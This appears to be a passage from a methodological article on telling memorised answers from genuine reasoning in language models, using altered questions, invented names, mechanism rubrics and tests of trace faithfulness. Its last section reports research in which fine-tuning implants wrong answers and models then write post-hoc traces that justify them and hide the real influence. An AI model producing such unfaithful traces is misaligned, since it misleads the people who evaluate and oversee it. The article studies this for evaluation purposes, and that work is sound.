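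A model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86% of the altered ones. All nine models answered without an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so some might have done better with more room to reason.

### Levels of variation

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) generated variants automatically and sorted them into three levels. They started with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and represented each problem as a short computer program. They changed the program, ran it to get the new correct answer, and had GPT-4o describe most of the changes in words. The last column shows how each edit might apply to a problem in which someone eats some of the day's eggs, bakes with others and sells the rest.

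| Level | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | None | The original problem |
| 2. Mutate | New values | The numbers of eggs are different |
| 2. Mutate | Useless information | An added fact has no effect on the income |
| 3. Imagine | Counterfactual | A final sentence supposes that baking took a different number of eggs |
| 3. Imagine | Added dependence | A final sentence introduces broken eggs, which reduce the number for sale |
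| 3. Imagine | Inserted condition | A final sentence sets one quantity to zero if another is large enough |

Most models solved about 95% of the original problems. Nearly all lost around 10 points when only the values changed, even though the steps stayed the same. Adding useless information lowered scores less, especially for larger models. Level 3 variants were the hardest, because the model had to revise something the problem had already stated.

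Xu and colleagues interpret the losses as partial reliance on recall. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Phi families, with OpenAI's o1 among the strongest, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The main experiments measured only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a model that recalled the original answer from one that made an arithmetic mistake. A count of the wrong answers that matched the original would have been useful.

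### Replacing real names with invented ones

Another approach is to replace the names in a question so that memorized facts about real people and places no longer help. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) introduces two collections of 6,290 documents with the same factual structure and the same wording apart from names and dates. One uses real names and the other invented ones.

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database. A language model chose the new names so that related names still matched. For example, Vancouver became Metronis and George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. The researchers moved dates by 39 years and removed any document whose real subject a model could still guess.

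They wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require combining facts from several documents. In one pair, the model must name the person after whom someone's birthplace was named. That someone is the actor Ryan Reynolds in the real-name version and "Derek Veylan" in the other. The knowledge advantage gap is the difference in performance:

KA = P(real names) − P(invented names)

Without any documents, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 20 out of 100 on the real-name questions and almost 0 on the invented-name questions. When given ten documents that included all the relevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so the reasoning was no harder in the invented world.

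Letting the models search for documents once before answering raised both scores but widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini, compared with no documents. The search system worked less well with invented names, so part of the remaining gap came from missing documents.

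Gu and colleagues also had the models navigate from one page to another by clicking links. When the models saw only the links, the gap was 31.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 20.5 for Gemini. Showing the full text of each page reduced the gap by 9.3 and 7.0 points, respectively. In the real-name world, one model inferred in its trace that the Ghent page probably links to pages about Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

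That step combines a recalled fact with an inference, so it counts as synthesis. The knowledge advantage gap measures how much a model benefits from everything it remembers, so it can't be read as the share of answers the model retrieved.

Renaming is also of limited use for many science questions. An evaluator could invent a name for the town or the herb in the street-lamp item, but a model could still recall that white lamps reduce seed production. Inventing names for moths and blue light as well would remove the knowledge the question is meant to test.

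### Supplying the missing knowledge

An evaluator can also keep the question the same and change the information that comes with it. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with DeR2, a benchmark made from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Doctoral students wrote a question from each paper and listed the concepts, theorems and formulas needed to answer it. They then found other papers containing those concepts and checked that none of them gave the answer. The researchers tested 14 models under four conditions.

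| Condition | What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question | 55.9% |
| Concepts | The question and the list of concepts | 75.4% |
| Relevant documents | The question and papers containing the concepts | 62.9% |
| Documents with distractors | The same papers, plus others on the topic that don't help | 51.2% |

The 19.5-point gap between "concepts" and "question only" measures the loss from not knowing or not thinking of the necessary concepts. The 12.5-point gap between "concepts" and "relevant documents" measures the loss from having to find the concepts in the papers. Ying and colleagues call this a retrieval loss, but it concerns reading supplied documents, not recall from training. The 11.7-point gap between the two document conditions measures the effect of distractors. Even when given the concepts, models missed about a quarter of the questions,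 mostly because they couldn't combine the concepts properly, though errors in the answer key or the automatic marking may explain some of these failures.

These gaps are only approximate. The researchers cut the middle out of long texts to shorten them, by default to 30,000 characters, so some models may have failed to find a concept because it was missing from their input. Documents can also keep a model from finding a solution it would have found without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2% with only the question and 53.7% with the full set of documents, whereas GPT-5.2 improved from 65.8% to 71.1%.

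The "question only" scores are surprisingly high. The 14 models answered more than half of the questions correctly, even though the students had kept only questions that a test model failed three times without the concepts. Stronger models may have derived the answers, or their training data may have included the source papers, and we can't tell which from averages.

Individual answers can reveal more. If a model repeatedly fails a question without the concepts and then solves it with them, it probably combined them to reach the answer. The concepts could also have prompted recall of the source paper, so the result is stronger evidence when the paper was published after the model's training cutoff.

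### A worked example

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) gives rules for editing puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth so that the answer changes. The edit should be small and keep the difficulty about the same, the same principle should solve both versions, and the new puzzle should have exactly one solution.

The original street-lamp item mentions only an evening-flowering herb, so a variant that described the insects would contain hints that the original lacked. To follow these rules, the evaluator first needs to expand the original so that both versions describe which insects pollinate the herb and which eat its seeds.

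In the revised original, night-flying moths pollinate the herb, and the caterpillars of a day-flying butterfly eat its seeds. The variant swaps these roles, so butterflies pollinate the herb and moth caterpillars eat its seeds. The new white lamps still attract moths and keep them away from the flowers, but now the moths lay fewer eggs there, so fewer caterpillars eat the seeds and the seed crop rises.

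| Version | Reasoning from the source mechanism | Recalling the study's result | Assuming that human interference harms plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: moths pollinate, butterfly caterpillars eat seeds | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Roles swapped: butterflies pollinate, moth caterpillars eat seeds | Rise | Fall | Fall |
| No moths: butterflies pollinate and their caterpillars eat seeds | Stay the same | Fall | Fall |
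| Lamps swapped: orange sodium lamps replace white LEDs | Rise | Fall, or rise if the model reverses the result | Fall |

Swapping the lamps is the weakest of the three edits. A model that has memorized only "white lamps, fewer seeds" can answer "orange lamps, more seeds" without using any information about moths. Swapping the insects' roles leaves the lamps unchanged, so a correct answer requires reasoning about what the moths do.

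Using all four versions also makes lucky guesses less of a problem. A model that picks at random has a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four right, compared with 1 in 3 for the original alone.

If a model answers "fall" when the roles are swapped, it hasn't followed the mechanism, but it may not have recalled the study either. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which tests models on altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, describes the same ambiguity. An answer that contradicts the altered puzzle can't have been derived from it, but may come from memory of the published solution or from general expectations about language. For the street-lamp item, the evaluator could try the variant on a similar model whose training ended before the preprint appeared. If that model also answers "fall", a shortcut is a likely explanation for both answers.

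A correct answer of "rise" suggests that the model can apply the mechanism to a new case, but the model may have learned the mechanism from the preprint or the textbook. It may also have recalled "fall" for the original question and used the mechanism only for the variant. Passing a variant is therefore only indirect evidence of how the model answered the original.

### Harder and ambiguous variants

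The riddle results are unlikely to be due to the variants being harder than the originals, because 100 people who took the same test solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. For the mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues compared questions that required the same number of steps and still found lower accuracy on the variants. Models even did worse on Level 3 variants with three steps than on original problems with seven.

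Problems with the same number of steps can still differ in difficulty. New random values can make the arithmetic more awkward, and an unfamiliar format may cause a model to fail even if it can do the calculation. Most models did considerably better on the variants when the prompt's worked examples included altered problems as well as originals, so format probably caused part of the drop in accuracy.

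An evaluator can reduce this problem by counting how often the model answers the variant with the original question's answer. Difficulty explains why a model gets a variant wrong, but usually not why it gives the answer that was correct before. This method works best when there are many possible answers. With only three, as in the street-lamp item, a model that is guessing will often choose the old answer by chance.

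Altered questions can also be ambiguous or faulty. In the altered cowboy riddle, a model could reasonably answer that the horse is called Sunday and that the cowboy left on a Monday. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per riddle but decided to accept other valid answers too. The models did much worse on the altered riddles under both rules. Xu and colleagues checked samples of each type of variant by hand and found that 0% to 6.7% were invalid, depending on the type. The rate was 3.3% for variants with new values, so faulty questions might explain about 3 of the 10 points that models lost on them.

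Science questions have an additional problem, because often nobody has tested the altered case. The answer key for the street-lamp variant contains only what the source mechanism predicts, and a real herb might respond differently. The question should therefore ask what follows from the stated facts. Several ecologists should answer it without seeing the key, and the evaluator should discard it if they disagree.

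### Mapping a variant onto a known problem

A model can also solve a variant by recognising a familiar problem in it. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, call this reduction. A reduction is a function f that converts an instance x of problem A into an instance f(x) of another problem, B, which the model knows how to solve. Memorisation is the special case in which f(x) = x, because the model has already seen the problem and doesn't need to convert it.

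They tested this with a logic puzzle called Muddy Children. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy and then repeatedly asks the children whether they know if their own is. Suppose there are two children, Ann and Ben, and only Ann is muddy. Ann sees that Ben is clean, so she knows she is muddy. Ben can't tell at first, but when Ann says she knows, he can infer that he is clean, since otherwise she would have been unsure.

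Gabay and colleagues made three sets of puzzles with ten participants each, and each set was further from the familiar version than the last. A program worked out the correct answers, which were "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The researchers also read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning traces from each set and counted those in which the model treated the puzzle as a version of a known one.

| Puzzle | Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Traces showing reduction |
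|---|---|---|
| Classic Muddy Children | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts who may have qualified for an Olympic final | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts who each see only some of the others' results | 66.8% | 15% |

Some of the gymnast puzzles contradicted what the model knew, for instance by requiring it to conclude that a famous gymnast had not qualified. Accuracy hardly changed. The traces suggest that the model often recognised the old puzzle and applied the standard solution, but an evaluator who had tested only a new story might have concluded from the accuracy that it was working everything out from scratch.

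Accuracy fell sharply when the gymnasts could see only some of the others' results. Gabay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model struggles when it can't reduce the puzzle to a familiar one. But keeping track of who can see whom may make the puzzle harder for any solver, and the researchers report no human scores for comparison. The traces are uncertain evidence too, since a model might make such a reduction while writing in the language of formal logic.

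Reduction applies a familiar method to a new problem, so it counts as synthesis, though sometimes only barely. For example, a model could answer the role-swapped street-lamp item by recalling another study in which lamps protected a plant from seed-eating moths.

Reduction can also fail because the model matches the question to the wrong known problem. A model that treats the role-swapped item as the original will answer "fall", much as the models treated the altered riddles as trick questions. An evaluator could test how far a model can go beyond familiar cases by following the role-swapped item with one about several plants whose pollinators and seed-eaters are active at different hours. Ecologists should attempt the same series so that the evaluator can tell how much of any drop in the model's accuracy is due to harder questions.

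## Scoring the reasoning against the source mechanism

Variants give only indirect evidence of how a model answered the original question. An evaluator can get more direct evidence by comparing the model's reasoning trace for that question with the explanation in the source. The comparison uses a mechanism rubric, which lists the steps in the source mechanism and gives each a weight.

### Building the rubric

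An evaluator can build and apply a rubric in seven stages:

1. Extract the mechanism from the source. Write out the full explanation, and note which parts the researchers tested and which they only proposed.
2. Split it into steps. Each step should make one claim that a grader can find, or fail to find, in a trace.
3. Mark the necessary steps. A step is necessary if the conclusion no longer follows without it.
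4. Weight the steps so that the weights add up to 1. Steps that take work to infer should count for more than steps the question gives away.
5. List acceptable alternative routes, meaning other explanations that fit the question and lead to the same answer.
6. List the wrong mechanisms that a model is likely to give for the right answer.
7. Score the traces, without telling the grader which answers were correct. If there are several acceptable routes, a trace gets the score of the route it matches best.

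Experts who haven't read the source can help list the alternative routes and wrong mechanisms, because their own attempts at the question will produce some of each. A written list of wrong mechanisms also helps a grader who might otherwise read a vague trace charitably.

For the original street-lamp item, the rubric might look like this:

| Claim in the trace | Status | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| White lamps attract more moths than sodium lamps | Necessary | 0.3 |
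| White lamps give off more blue light, which attracts moths | Supporting | 0.1 |
| Moths circling a lamp don't visit flowers | Necessary | 0.3 |
| Only moths pollinate the herb | Necessary | 0.3 |
| Bats hunting at the lamps eat the moths | Alternative to moths not visiting flowers | 0.3 |
| White lamps are hotter and dry out the verge | Wrong, since LEDs run cooler | 0 |
| The lamps disturb the bees that pollinate the herb | Wrong, since bees seldom fly in the evening | 0 |

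The trace "white lamps attract moths, so the seed crop falls" scores 0.3. A trace that also includes the blue light and the moths ignoring the flowers scores 0.7, even though it doesn't explain why the seed crop falls, because it omits the fact that moths pollinate the herb. The evaluator should therefore report both the weighted score and whether the trace contains all the necessary steps.

Language models can draft a rubric, but not yet reliably. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had ten models turn the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles into chains of inferences, each labelled by type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, got 41.4% of its steps right, as judged by a panel of three other language model runs. Claude Opus 4 captured more of the articles' key concepts (69.7%, against Gemini's 54.1%), but only 24.2% of its steps were valid. Those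 models date from 2025, and some of the failures were formal, because a step with an invalid combination of labels counted as wrong.

Models seem to extract reasoning more reliably when the source spells it out. For *oMeBench*, a test on chemical reactions, Xu and Zhang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the mechanisms, and experts had to correct 189 of the 196 entries. Physicians who checked 100 cases in *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) judged 93% of the machine-extracted reasoning to be faithful to the source and clinically relevant. Doctors had stated those reasons in prose, so the model only had to find them. Experts should still check every rubric, since one mistake affects every trace scored with it.

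### Matching the steps of a chemical reaction

A reaction mechanism is the sequence of elementary steps that turns the starting materials into the product through short-lived molecules called intermediates. Xu and Zhang took their 196 reactions, with 858 steps in all, from textbooks and reaction databases. The model receives the starting materials, the product and the conditions. For each step, it must choose a step type from a fixed list and write the resulting intermediate in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text.

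The weights reflect how hard chemists consider each kind of step. A proton transfer has a base weight of 1, and a pericyclic step, in which several bonds change together around a ring, has a base weight of 4. In the four-step Nazarov cyclisation, the ring-closing step has 57% of the total weight and the final proton transfer has 8%.

A program then pairs the model's steps with the reference steps in order, using an algorithm that biologists use to align genetic sequences. It can skip a step on either side, so one missing or superfluous step doesn't put all the later ones out of line. For reference step k, let wₖ be the weight, tₖ the type and Iₖ the intermediate, and let t̂ₖ and Îₖ be the type and intermediate in the model's matching step. The two scores are:

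total score = Σ wₖ · 1[t̂ₖ = tₖ] · 1[Îₖ = Iₖ]

partial score = Σ wₖ · 1[t̂ₖ = tₖ] · σ(Îₖ, Iₖ)

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The similarity σ measures how many structural features the two molecules share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program sets values below 0.60 to 0. Both scores require the right type of step, on the reasoning that a model hasn't understood a step if it misnames what happens in it.

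Suppose a mechanism has three steps with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Weight | Type of step | Intermediate | Adds to total score | Adds to partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Right | Exact | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Right | Similarity 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Wrong | Any | 0 | 0 |
| | | **Sum** | **0.2** | **0.6** |

Outcome-only grading would give this answer full marks if the final product was right. The 0.60 cut-off can also change the score a lot. If the similarity in the middle row were 0.55, the partial score would drop from 0.6 to 0.2.

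Xu and Zhang describe a model that proposed an implausible mechanism for a reaction in which a base turns a nitrogen-containing compound into a small hydrocarbon. The model's first step was correct, but it then removed a proton from the wrong place and formed a negatively charged carbon where the accepted mechanism has a positively charged one. It still ended with the right molecule, which is unsurprising because the prompt had given it the product.

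Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest partial score, 51.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.2. Gemini's score fell from 77.1 on easy reactions to 36.9 on hard ones. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

These numbers are better for comparing models than for judging how much of a mechanism a model knows. When Xu and Zhang switched to a similarity measure based on the overall shape of the molecule, 13 models stayed in the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial score rose from 37.9 to 50.4. Invalid or inconsistent structures made up 35.4% of that model's errors, and in some of those cases it may have known the chemistry but written the SMILES incorrectly. Extra steps don't lower the score, because the penalty for them only breaks ties between alignments, so a model could raise its score by listing more steps than it needs.

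### Counting the reasons in a diagnosis

Most explanations aren't written in a notation that a program can compare, so a grader has to look for each step in ordinary prose. Wu and colleagues did this with medical case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and explain how they reached a diagnosis. They turned 14,489 published reports into questions and set aside 897 for testing. The model was given the patient's details and asked to name the disease. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked which of the doctors' reasons appeared in the model's trace.

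They call the resulting measure "reasoning recall". If Rᵢ is the set of reasons in case report i and Tᵢ is the set of reasons in the model's trace, the score for that case is

cᵢ = |Rᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

which is the share of the doctors' reasons that the model also gave. The benchmark score is the average over all cases. ("Recall" here is the statistical term for the share of relevant items found, and has nothing to do with memory.)

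One patient had Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, and developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the transplant drug tacrolimus, and other medical or drug-related causes. Llama 3.1 8B ruled out only Wilson disease, so it scored 1 out of 3, and its diagnosis was wrong. After fine-tuning on other case reports, it gave all three reasons and the right diagnosis.

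DeepSeek-R1 had the highest reasoning recall, at 64.2%, followed by QwQ-32B at 59.0%. R1 found the right diagnosis for 32.0% of cases on a single attempt and for 48.0% in at least one of ten attempts. If any of the ten attempts reached the correct diagnosis, the researchers scored a trace from a correct attempt. Even if those traces covered all of the doctors' reasons, the traces with wrong diagnoses must have covered at least about 31% on average, because (64.2 − 48.0) / 52.0 is about 0.31. A model can therefore give a fair part of the doctors' reasons and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

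Wu and colleagues couldn't score the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model they tested, because its full traces weren't available. Any method that scores traces has the same limitation. The grader seemed reliable, since a physician agreed with 84 of the 89 decisions checked, though that is a small sample.

Wu and colleagues measure recall because case reports don't list every reason the doctors had. Precision, the share of the model's reasons that also appear in the report, would penalise a model for a sound reason that the doctors left out. But bad reasons in a trace don't lower its recall. In the schizophrenia case, the fine-tuned Llama model also dismissed transplant rejection because the patient's tacrolimus level was low. Too little of the drug makes rejection more likely, but the trace still scored 3 out of 3.

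Longer traces also tend to score higher on recall. Across the models, reasoning recall correlated with trace length (0.79) and with diagnostic accuracy (0.71). There were too few models to separate the effects of length and accuracy, and better models may write more. An evaluator can keep recall as the main score and separately count the claims in a trace that are false or contradict the question. This count penalises the mistake about tacrolimus but not a valid reason that the source omits.

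### Scoring ideas that have no single right answer

A rubric works best when a question has one accepted explanation. Many research problems have several good solutions, so one response is to score proposals without a reference solution. In *Matter to Mechanism*, Sourav, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 2,645 problems from materials science papers, many of them about batteries, and asked for a solution to each and an explanation of why it should work. Formulas score each proposal on six qualities, including the coherence of the reasoning, the fit with the problem and the specificity of the mechanism, and combine the six scores into one from 0 to 1.

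One of their examples is about a battery cathode that conducts lithium ions and electrons poorly:

| Proposal | Coherence | Specificity of mechanism | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source paper's idea: add fluorine, use smaller particles, coat them with carbon | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.608 |
| A vague idea: optimise the composition and microstructure | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.403 |
| A different idea: replace some of the metal atoms with molybdenum and niobium | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.612 |

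(The published weights actually give composites of 0.599, 0.458 and 0.610, but the order is the same.)

The vague proposal has the most coherent reasoning but almost no mechanism. The full results show the same pattern. A Gemini model prompted directly scored nearly as high as the source papers on coherence (0.746 compared with 0.763) but far lower on specificity (0.038 compared with 0.207). An evaluator impressed by coherent reasoning may be responding to the quality that models produce most easily.

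The formulas don't measure whether a mechanism is true. The specificity score depends on the explanation's length and on how many technical terms, measured quantities and laboratory techniques it contains. In the street-lamp case, "blue light draws moths to the flowers" contains the right words but gets the mechanism backwards. Sourav and colleagues describe their measures as proxies and tested some ways to inflate the scores. Repeating the problem's wording raised the fit score by 0.13 but lowered the composite by 0.035.

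They also argue that scoring without a reference reduces the effect of memorisation, since a model gets no direct credit for matching the paper. But a recalled idea is likely to be specific and relevant, so it would score well anyway. Without the reference, the evaluator also couldn't check whether the answer closely resembles the source, which can be a sign of recall.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's idea by its similarity to a reference idea from a real paper. The model reads summaries of two earlier papers and proposes an idea that builds on both. Gemini 3 Pro then rates, from 1 to 10, how similar the proposal is to the reference. A 5 or 6 means the ideas overlap but the proposal misses at least one core mechanism or makes different assumptions, and a 7 or 8 means only minor differences. Sharing a topic or being a reasonable extension isn't enough for a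 high rating.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.43 as a contestant, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with similarity ratings as its reward reached 5.97. On 60 proposals, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average of two doctoral students' ratings.

A good idea can get a low rating. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that the real paper's idea is only one of many that could have followed from the two earlier papers. The reference may not be the real paper's main idea either, because the extraction instructions allowed any technique or design choice that combined the two earlier papers. The ratings therefore measure how well a model anticipates one particular paper, which is a narrower skill than proposing a good mechanism.

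Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026), in *ProjectionBench*, varied how much the model knows about a study before it predicts the result. They used 45 papers on materials from March 2026. At first the model sees only the topic and the research question. It then also gets the null hypothesis, a statement that the treatment makes no difference, and finally the experimental procedure. GPT-5 splits the prediction and the real result into separate claims and compares them. These are the F1 scores:

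| Model | Topic and question | With null hypothesis | With procedure as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The null hypothesis helped much more than the procedure, probably because it includes the variables the researchers measured. The models had little left to do except choose a direction for each effect.

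ProjectionBench scores predicted outcomes, and its prompt rules out explanations, so its results don't measure how well a model explains mechanisms. But an evaluator could use the same staged disclosure with a rubric, revealing one condition at a time and recording when each step appears in the trace. Suppose the first version of the street-lamp item describes the plant only as "a herb", the next adds that it flowers in the evening, and the last adds that moths are its only pollinator. If a model answers the first version by explaining that moths are the herb's only pollinator, it must have assumed or recalled this, because it can't have inferred it from the question.

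### What a match does and does not show

A trace that contains all the necessary steps is strong evidence against guessing. A model that picks "fall" at random may be right by luck, but it is very unlikely to also produce the correct account of the moths. Such a trace is also evidence that the model didn't reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, such as assuming that human interference always harms plants.

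It doesn't count against retrieval in the same way. If the training data contained the source mechanism, a model could recite every step and get a perfect score. A match is evidence against retrieval only to the extent that the text the model saw left the mechanism out, so how to interpret it depends on the exposure audit:

| What the training data contained | What a full match suggests |
|---|---|
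| Nothing about the study | The model synthesised both the mechanism and the answer |
| The result only, as in the newspaper article | The model assembled the mechanism, but may have recalled the answer first and explained it afterwards |
| The result and part of the mechanism | The model supplied the missing links and joined them to the rest, but may have recalled everything else |
| The result and the whole mechanism, as in the preprint | The model may have synthesised or recalled both |
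| Unknown | The model probably didn't guess, but may have recalled everything |

If the model could have read only some of the steps, the evaluator can add up the weights of the rest. For a model that had seen only the forum thread and the review article, 0.9 of the rubric's weight goes to steps already in its training data, and 0.1 to steps it could not have read. A perfect score would then show only that the model could connect two texts and add the point about blue light.

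Existing scores are of little use for ruling out retrieval. The reactions in oMeBench come from textbooks and databases, so a model could get even a perfect score from memory. Most of the reports in MedCaseReasoning had been freely available online for some time, but more than 500 date from 2025. An evaluator could calculate reasoning recall separately for the cases that appeared after a model's training cutoff.

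The test papers in GIANTS appeared after July 2023, later than any paper in the fine-tuning data. But Qwen3-4B dates from 2025, so some of the test papers predate the end of its pre-training data. The low similarity ratings suggest that the models seldom recalled the papers, or at least didn't connect them with the two summaries.

ProjectionBench is the strictest about dates, because Lew and colleagues chose recent papers to avoid the models' training data. But several of the 45 papers are reviews, and a review published in March 2026 draws its conclusions from older work that a model may have read. The group on bioactive materials includes a narrative review of low-protein foods and an article on current trends in food safety analysis. GPT-5.4, given only the topic and question, scored 0.84 on that group and 0.64 and 0.62 on the other two. Recall of the older literature may partly explain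 the higher score.

A model can also match a mechanism by adapting one from a similar reaction. When Xu and Zhang added three worked examples to the prompt, using the reactions most similar to the one in the question, the partial score rose from 48.2 to 67.7 for GPT-5.5 and from 51.3 to 71.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5's score rose by more than 20 points with similar examples but barely changed with random ones. Similar mechanisms in the training data could plausibly help in the same way. Adapting one to a new reaction counts as synthesis, though a modest kind if the two reactions differ by only a few atoms.

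### Signs of working it out

When the exposure is unknown, the trace can still provide evidence for or against retrieval. One sign against retrieval is that the model derives its steps from conditions in the question. For example, "The herb flowers in the evening, when few bees are flying, so moths probably pollinate it" infers the pollinator from the flowering time, while "the herb is moth-pollinated" only states it. The rubric gives both the same credit, so the grader should record separately whether the trace justifies each step.

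An answer is also stronger evidence of synthesis if the model considers rival explanations and gives a reason for rejecting them. For the street-lamp item, it might consider whether the extra light could help the herb grow and set more seed. Rivals that the source doesn't mention are the most informative, because the model could recall the others along with the source's explanation. This distinction matters especially for MedCaseReasoning, since Wu and colleagues selected reports in which the doctors discussed alternative diagnoses.

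Finally, the trace should contain no details from the source that the question doesn't imply. If a model names the valley where the ecologists worked, or gives the exact percentage by which the seed crop fell, it has almost certainly recalled the study or something written about it. Their absence is weaker evidence of synthesis, because a model may recall a finding without such details or leave them out.

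Training can produce the first two signs even when a model hasn't done the reasoning they suggest. Wu and colleagues made their fine-tuning data by having each model join the doctors' published reasons into a continuous trace. In one experiment, He-Yueya and colleagues similarly had Gemini 3 Pro write step-by-step reasoning towards an idea taken from the real paper. These traces read as if someone were working towards an unknown answer, although the answer was known from the start. A model trained on them may write the same way about an answer it has recalled.

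### Valid reasoning that the rubric marks wrong

A rubric can also fail a trace whose reasoning is sound but differs from the source's. When Sourav and colleagues scored ideas without a reference, the molybdenum and niobium proposal for the battery cathode scored slightly higher than the source paper's idea. A rubric made from the paper would have given the proposal almost no credit. In medicine, Wu and colleagues warn that reasoning recall measures agreement with how clinicians tend to reason, and that there is no single gold standard.

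Sometimes the disagreement is only about what to call a step. In one reaction that Xu and Zhang discuss, a model labelled a step as a proton transfer, and the expert commented that chemists more often regard it as an elimination. Xu and Zhang's scoring rule gives no credit for a step with the wrong label, even if the intermediate is correct.

The source can also be wrong. A rubric based on the paper about processed meat and pancreatic cancer would have rewarded answers that repeated its disputed nitrite explanation and penalised any that raised doubts about it. The evaluator should therefore note which steps the researchers tested, and give little or no weight to those they only proposed.

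Marking a valid alternative explanation as wrong is especially harmful when the aim is to tell synthesis from retrieval, because it discards some of the best evidence of synthesis. The model can't have copied that explanation from the source, or from the summaries and news stories that repeat the source's mechanism. It may have found the explanation in work on another subject, but a valid alternative is still better evidence of synthesis than a match with a mechanism that was in the training data.

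Experts should review traces with correct answers but low rubric scores. The evaluator should mix in some low-scoring traces with wrong answers and remove the final answers, so that the experts judge only the reasoning. They should check whether each step follows from the question and accepted facts, and work out what the same reasoning would predict if conditions changed.

A trace might explain the fall in the herb's seed crop by saying that bats gather at the white lamps and eat the moths that pollinate it. In the variant where butterflies pollinate the herb and moth caterpillars eat its seeds, the same reasoning correctly predicts that the seed crop will rise. A trace that attributes the fall to heat from the lamps predicts a fall in both versions, so it fails even though its answer to the original question was correct.

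If the experts accept a new route, the evaluator should add it to the rubric and rescore all the traces, because other models may have used it too. The evaluator can also use the review to estimate how often the rubric is wrong. If the experts accept 12 of 60 randomly chosen traces with correct answers and low scores, then about 20% of such traces contain valid reasoning that the rubric missed.

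## Checking whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A reasoning trace can contain every step of the source mechanism and still have played no part in producing the answer. A model that learned the street-lamp result from the newspaper article could settle on "fall" as soon as it read the question, then write an accurate account of lamps, moths and pollination that ends in "fall". This post-hoc explanation would get a full rubric score, and it might look exactly like the trace of a model that reasoned from the moths to the result.

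To tell these apart, an evaluator has to test the trace's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects the process that produced the answer. The evaluator can't observe that process directly but can check what should follow if the trace is faithful. If the answer depended on the trace, changing a step should change the answer. If the model worked out the answer while writing, it shouldn't have been able to give the same answer before writing the trace. If something else influenced the answer, that influence should appear in the trace.

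Reasoning traces often leave out things that influenced the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, describe earlier experiments in which the answer to every worked example in a prompt was option A. This made models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their traces didn't include this influence.

Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A model can write out the faulty reasoning it really used, or a perfect derivation that it didn't use.

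### Planting a cue in the trace and an answer in memory

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues controlled what the models had memorised. They tested 11 open reasoning models with at most 32 billion weights. Five were distilled models, which had learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. They classify the other six as products of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own traces and earns rewards for correct answers. They gave each model only multiple-choice questions that it had already answered correctly, drawn from benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA.

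In one experiment, the researchers interfered with a model's trace for a question by adding a misleading cue (for example, that a reliable expert suggests B when the model had answered A) and having the model continue from there. In another, they interfered with the model's memory by fine-tuning it to give a specific wrong answer to a question, choosing the wrong option that the original model had considered most likely. They then asked the question in the ordinary way, and the model wrote a new trace and answer.

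Let y′ be the new answer, yᵣ the answer in the cue, yₜ the implanted answer, and A(z′) the answer that the new trace z′ argues for. Wang and colleagues define three measures:

- reasoning perturbation success rate (R-PSR) = share of questions with y′ = yᵣ
- retrieval perturbation success rate (T-PSR) = share of questions with y′ = yₜ
- post-hoc explanation rate (PER) = share of questions with y′ = yₜ and A(z′) = yₜ

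Suppose the researchers implant wrong answers to 100 questions and the model gives 40 of those answers. In 30 cases its trace argues for the wrong answer, and in the other 10 the trace reaches a different conclusion from the final answer. T-PSR is then 40% and PER is 30%. A reader could easily spot the 10 contradictions but couldn't tell from the other 30 traces that the answers came from memory.

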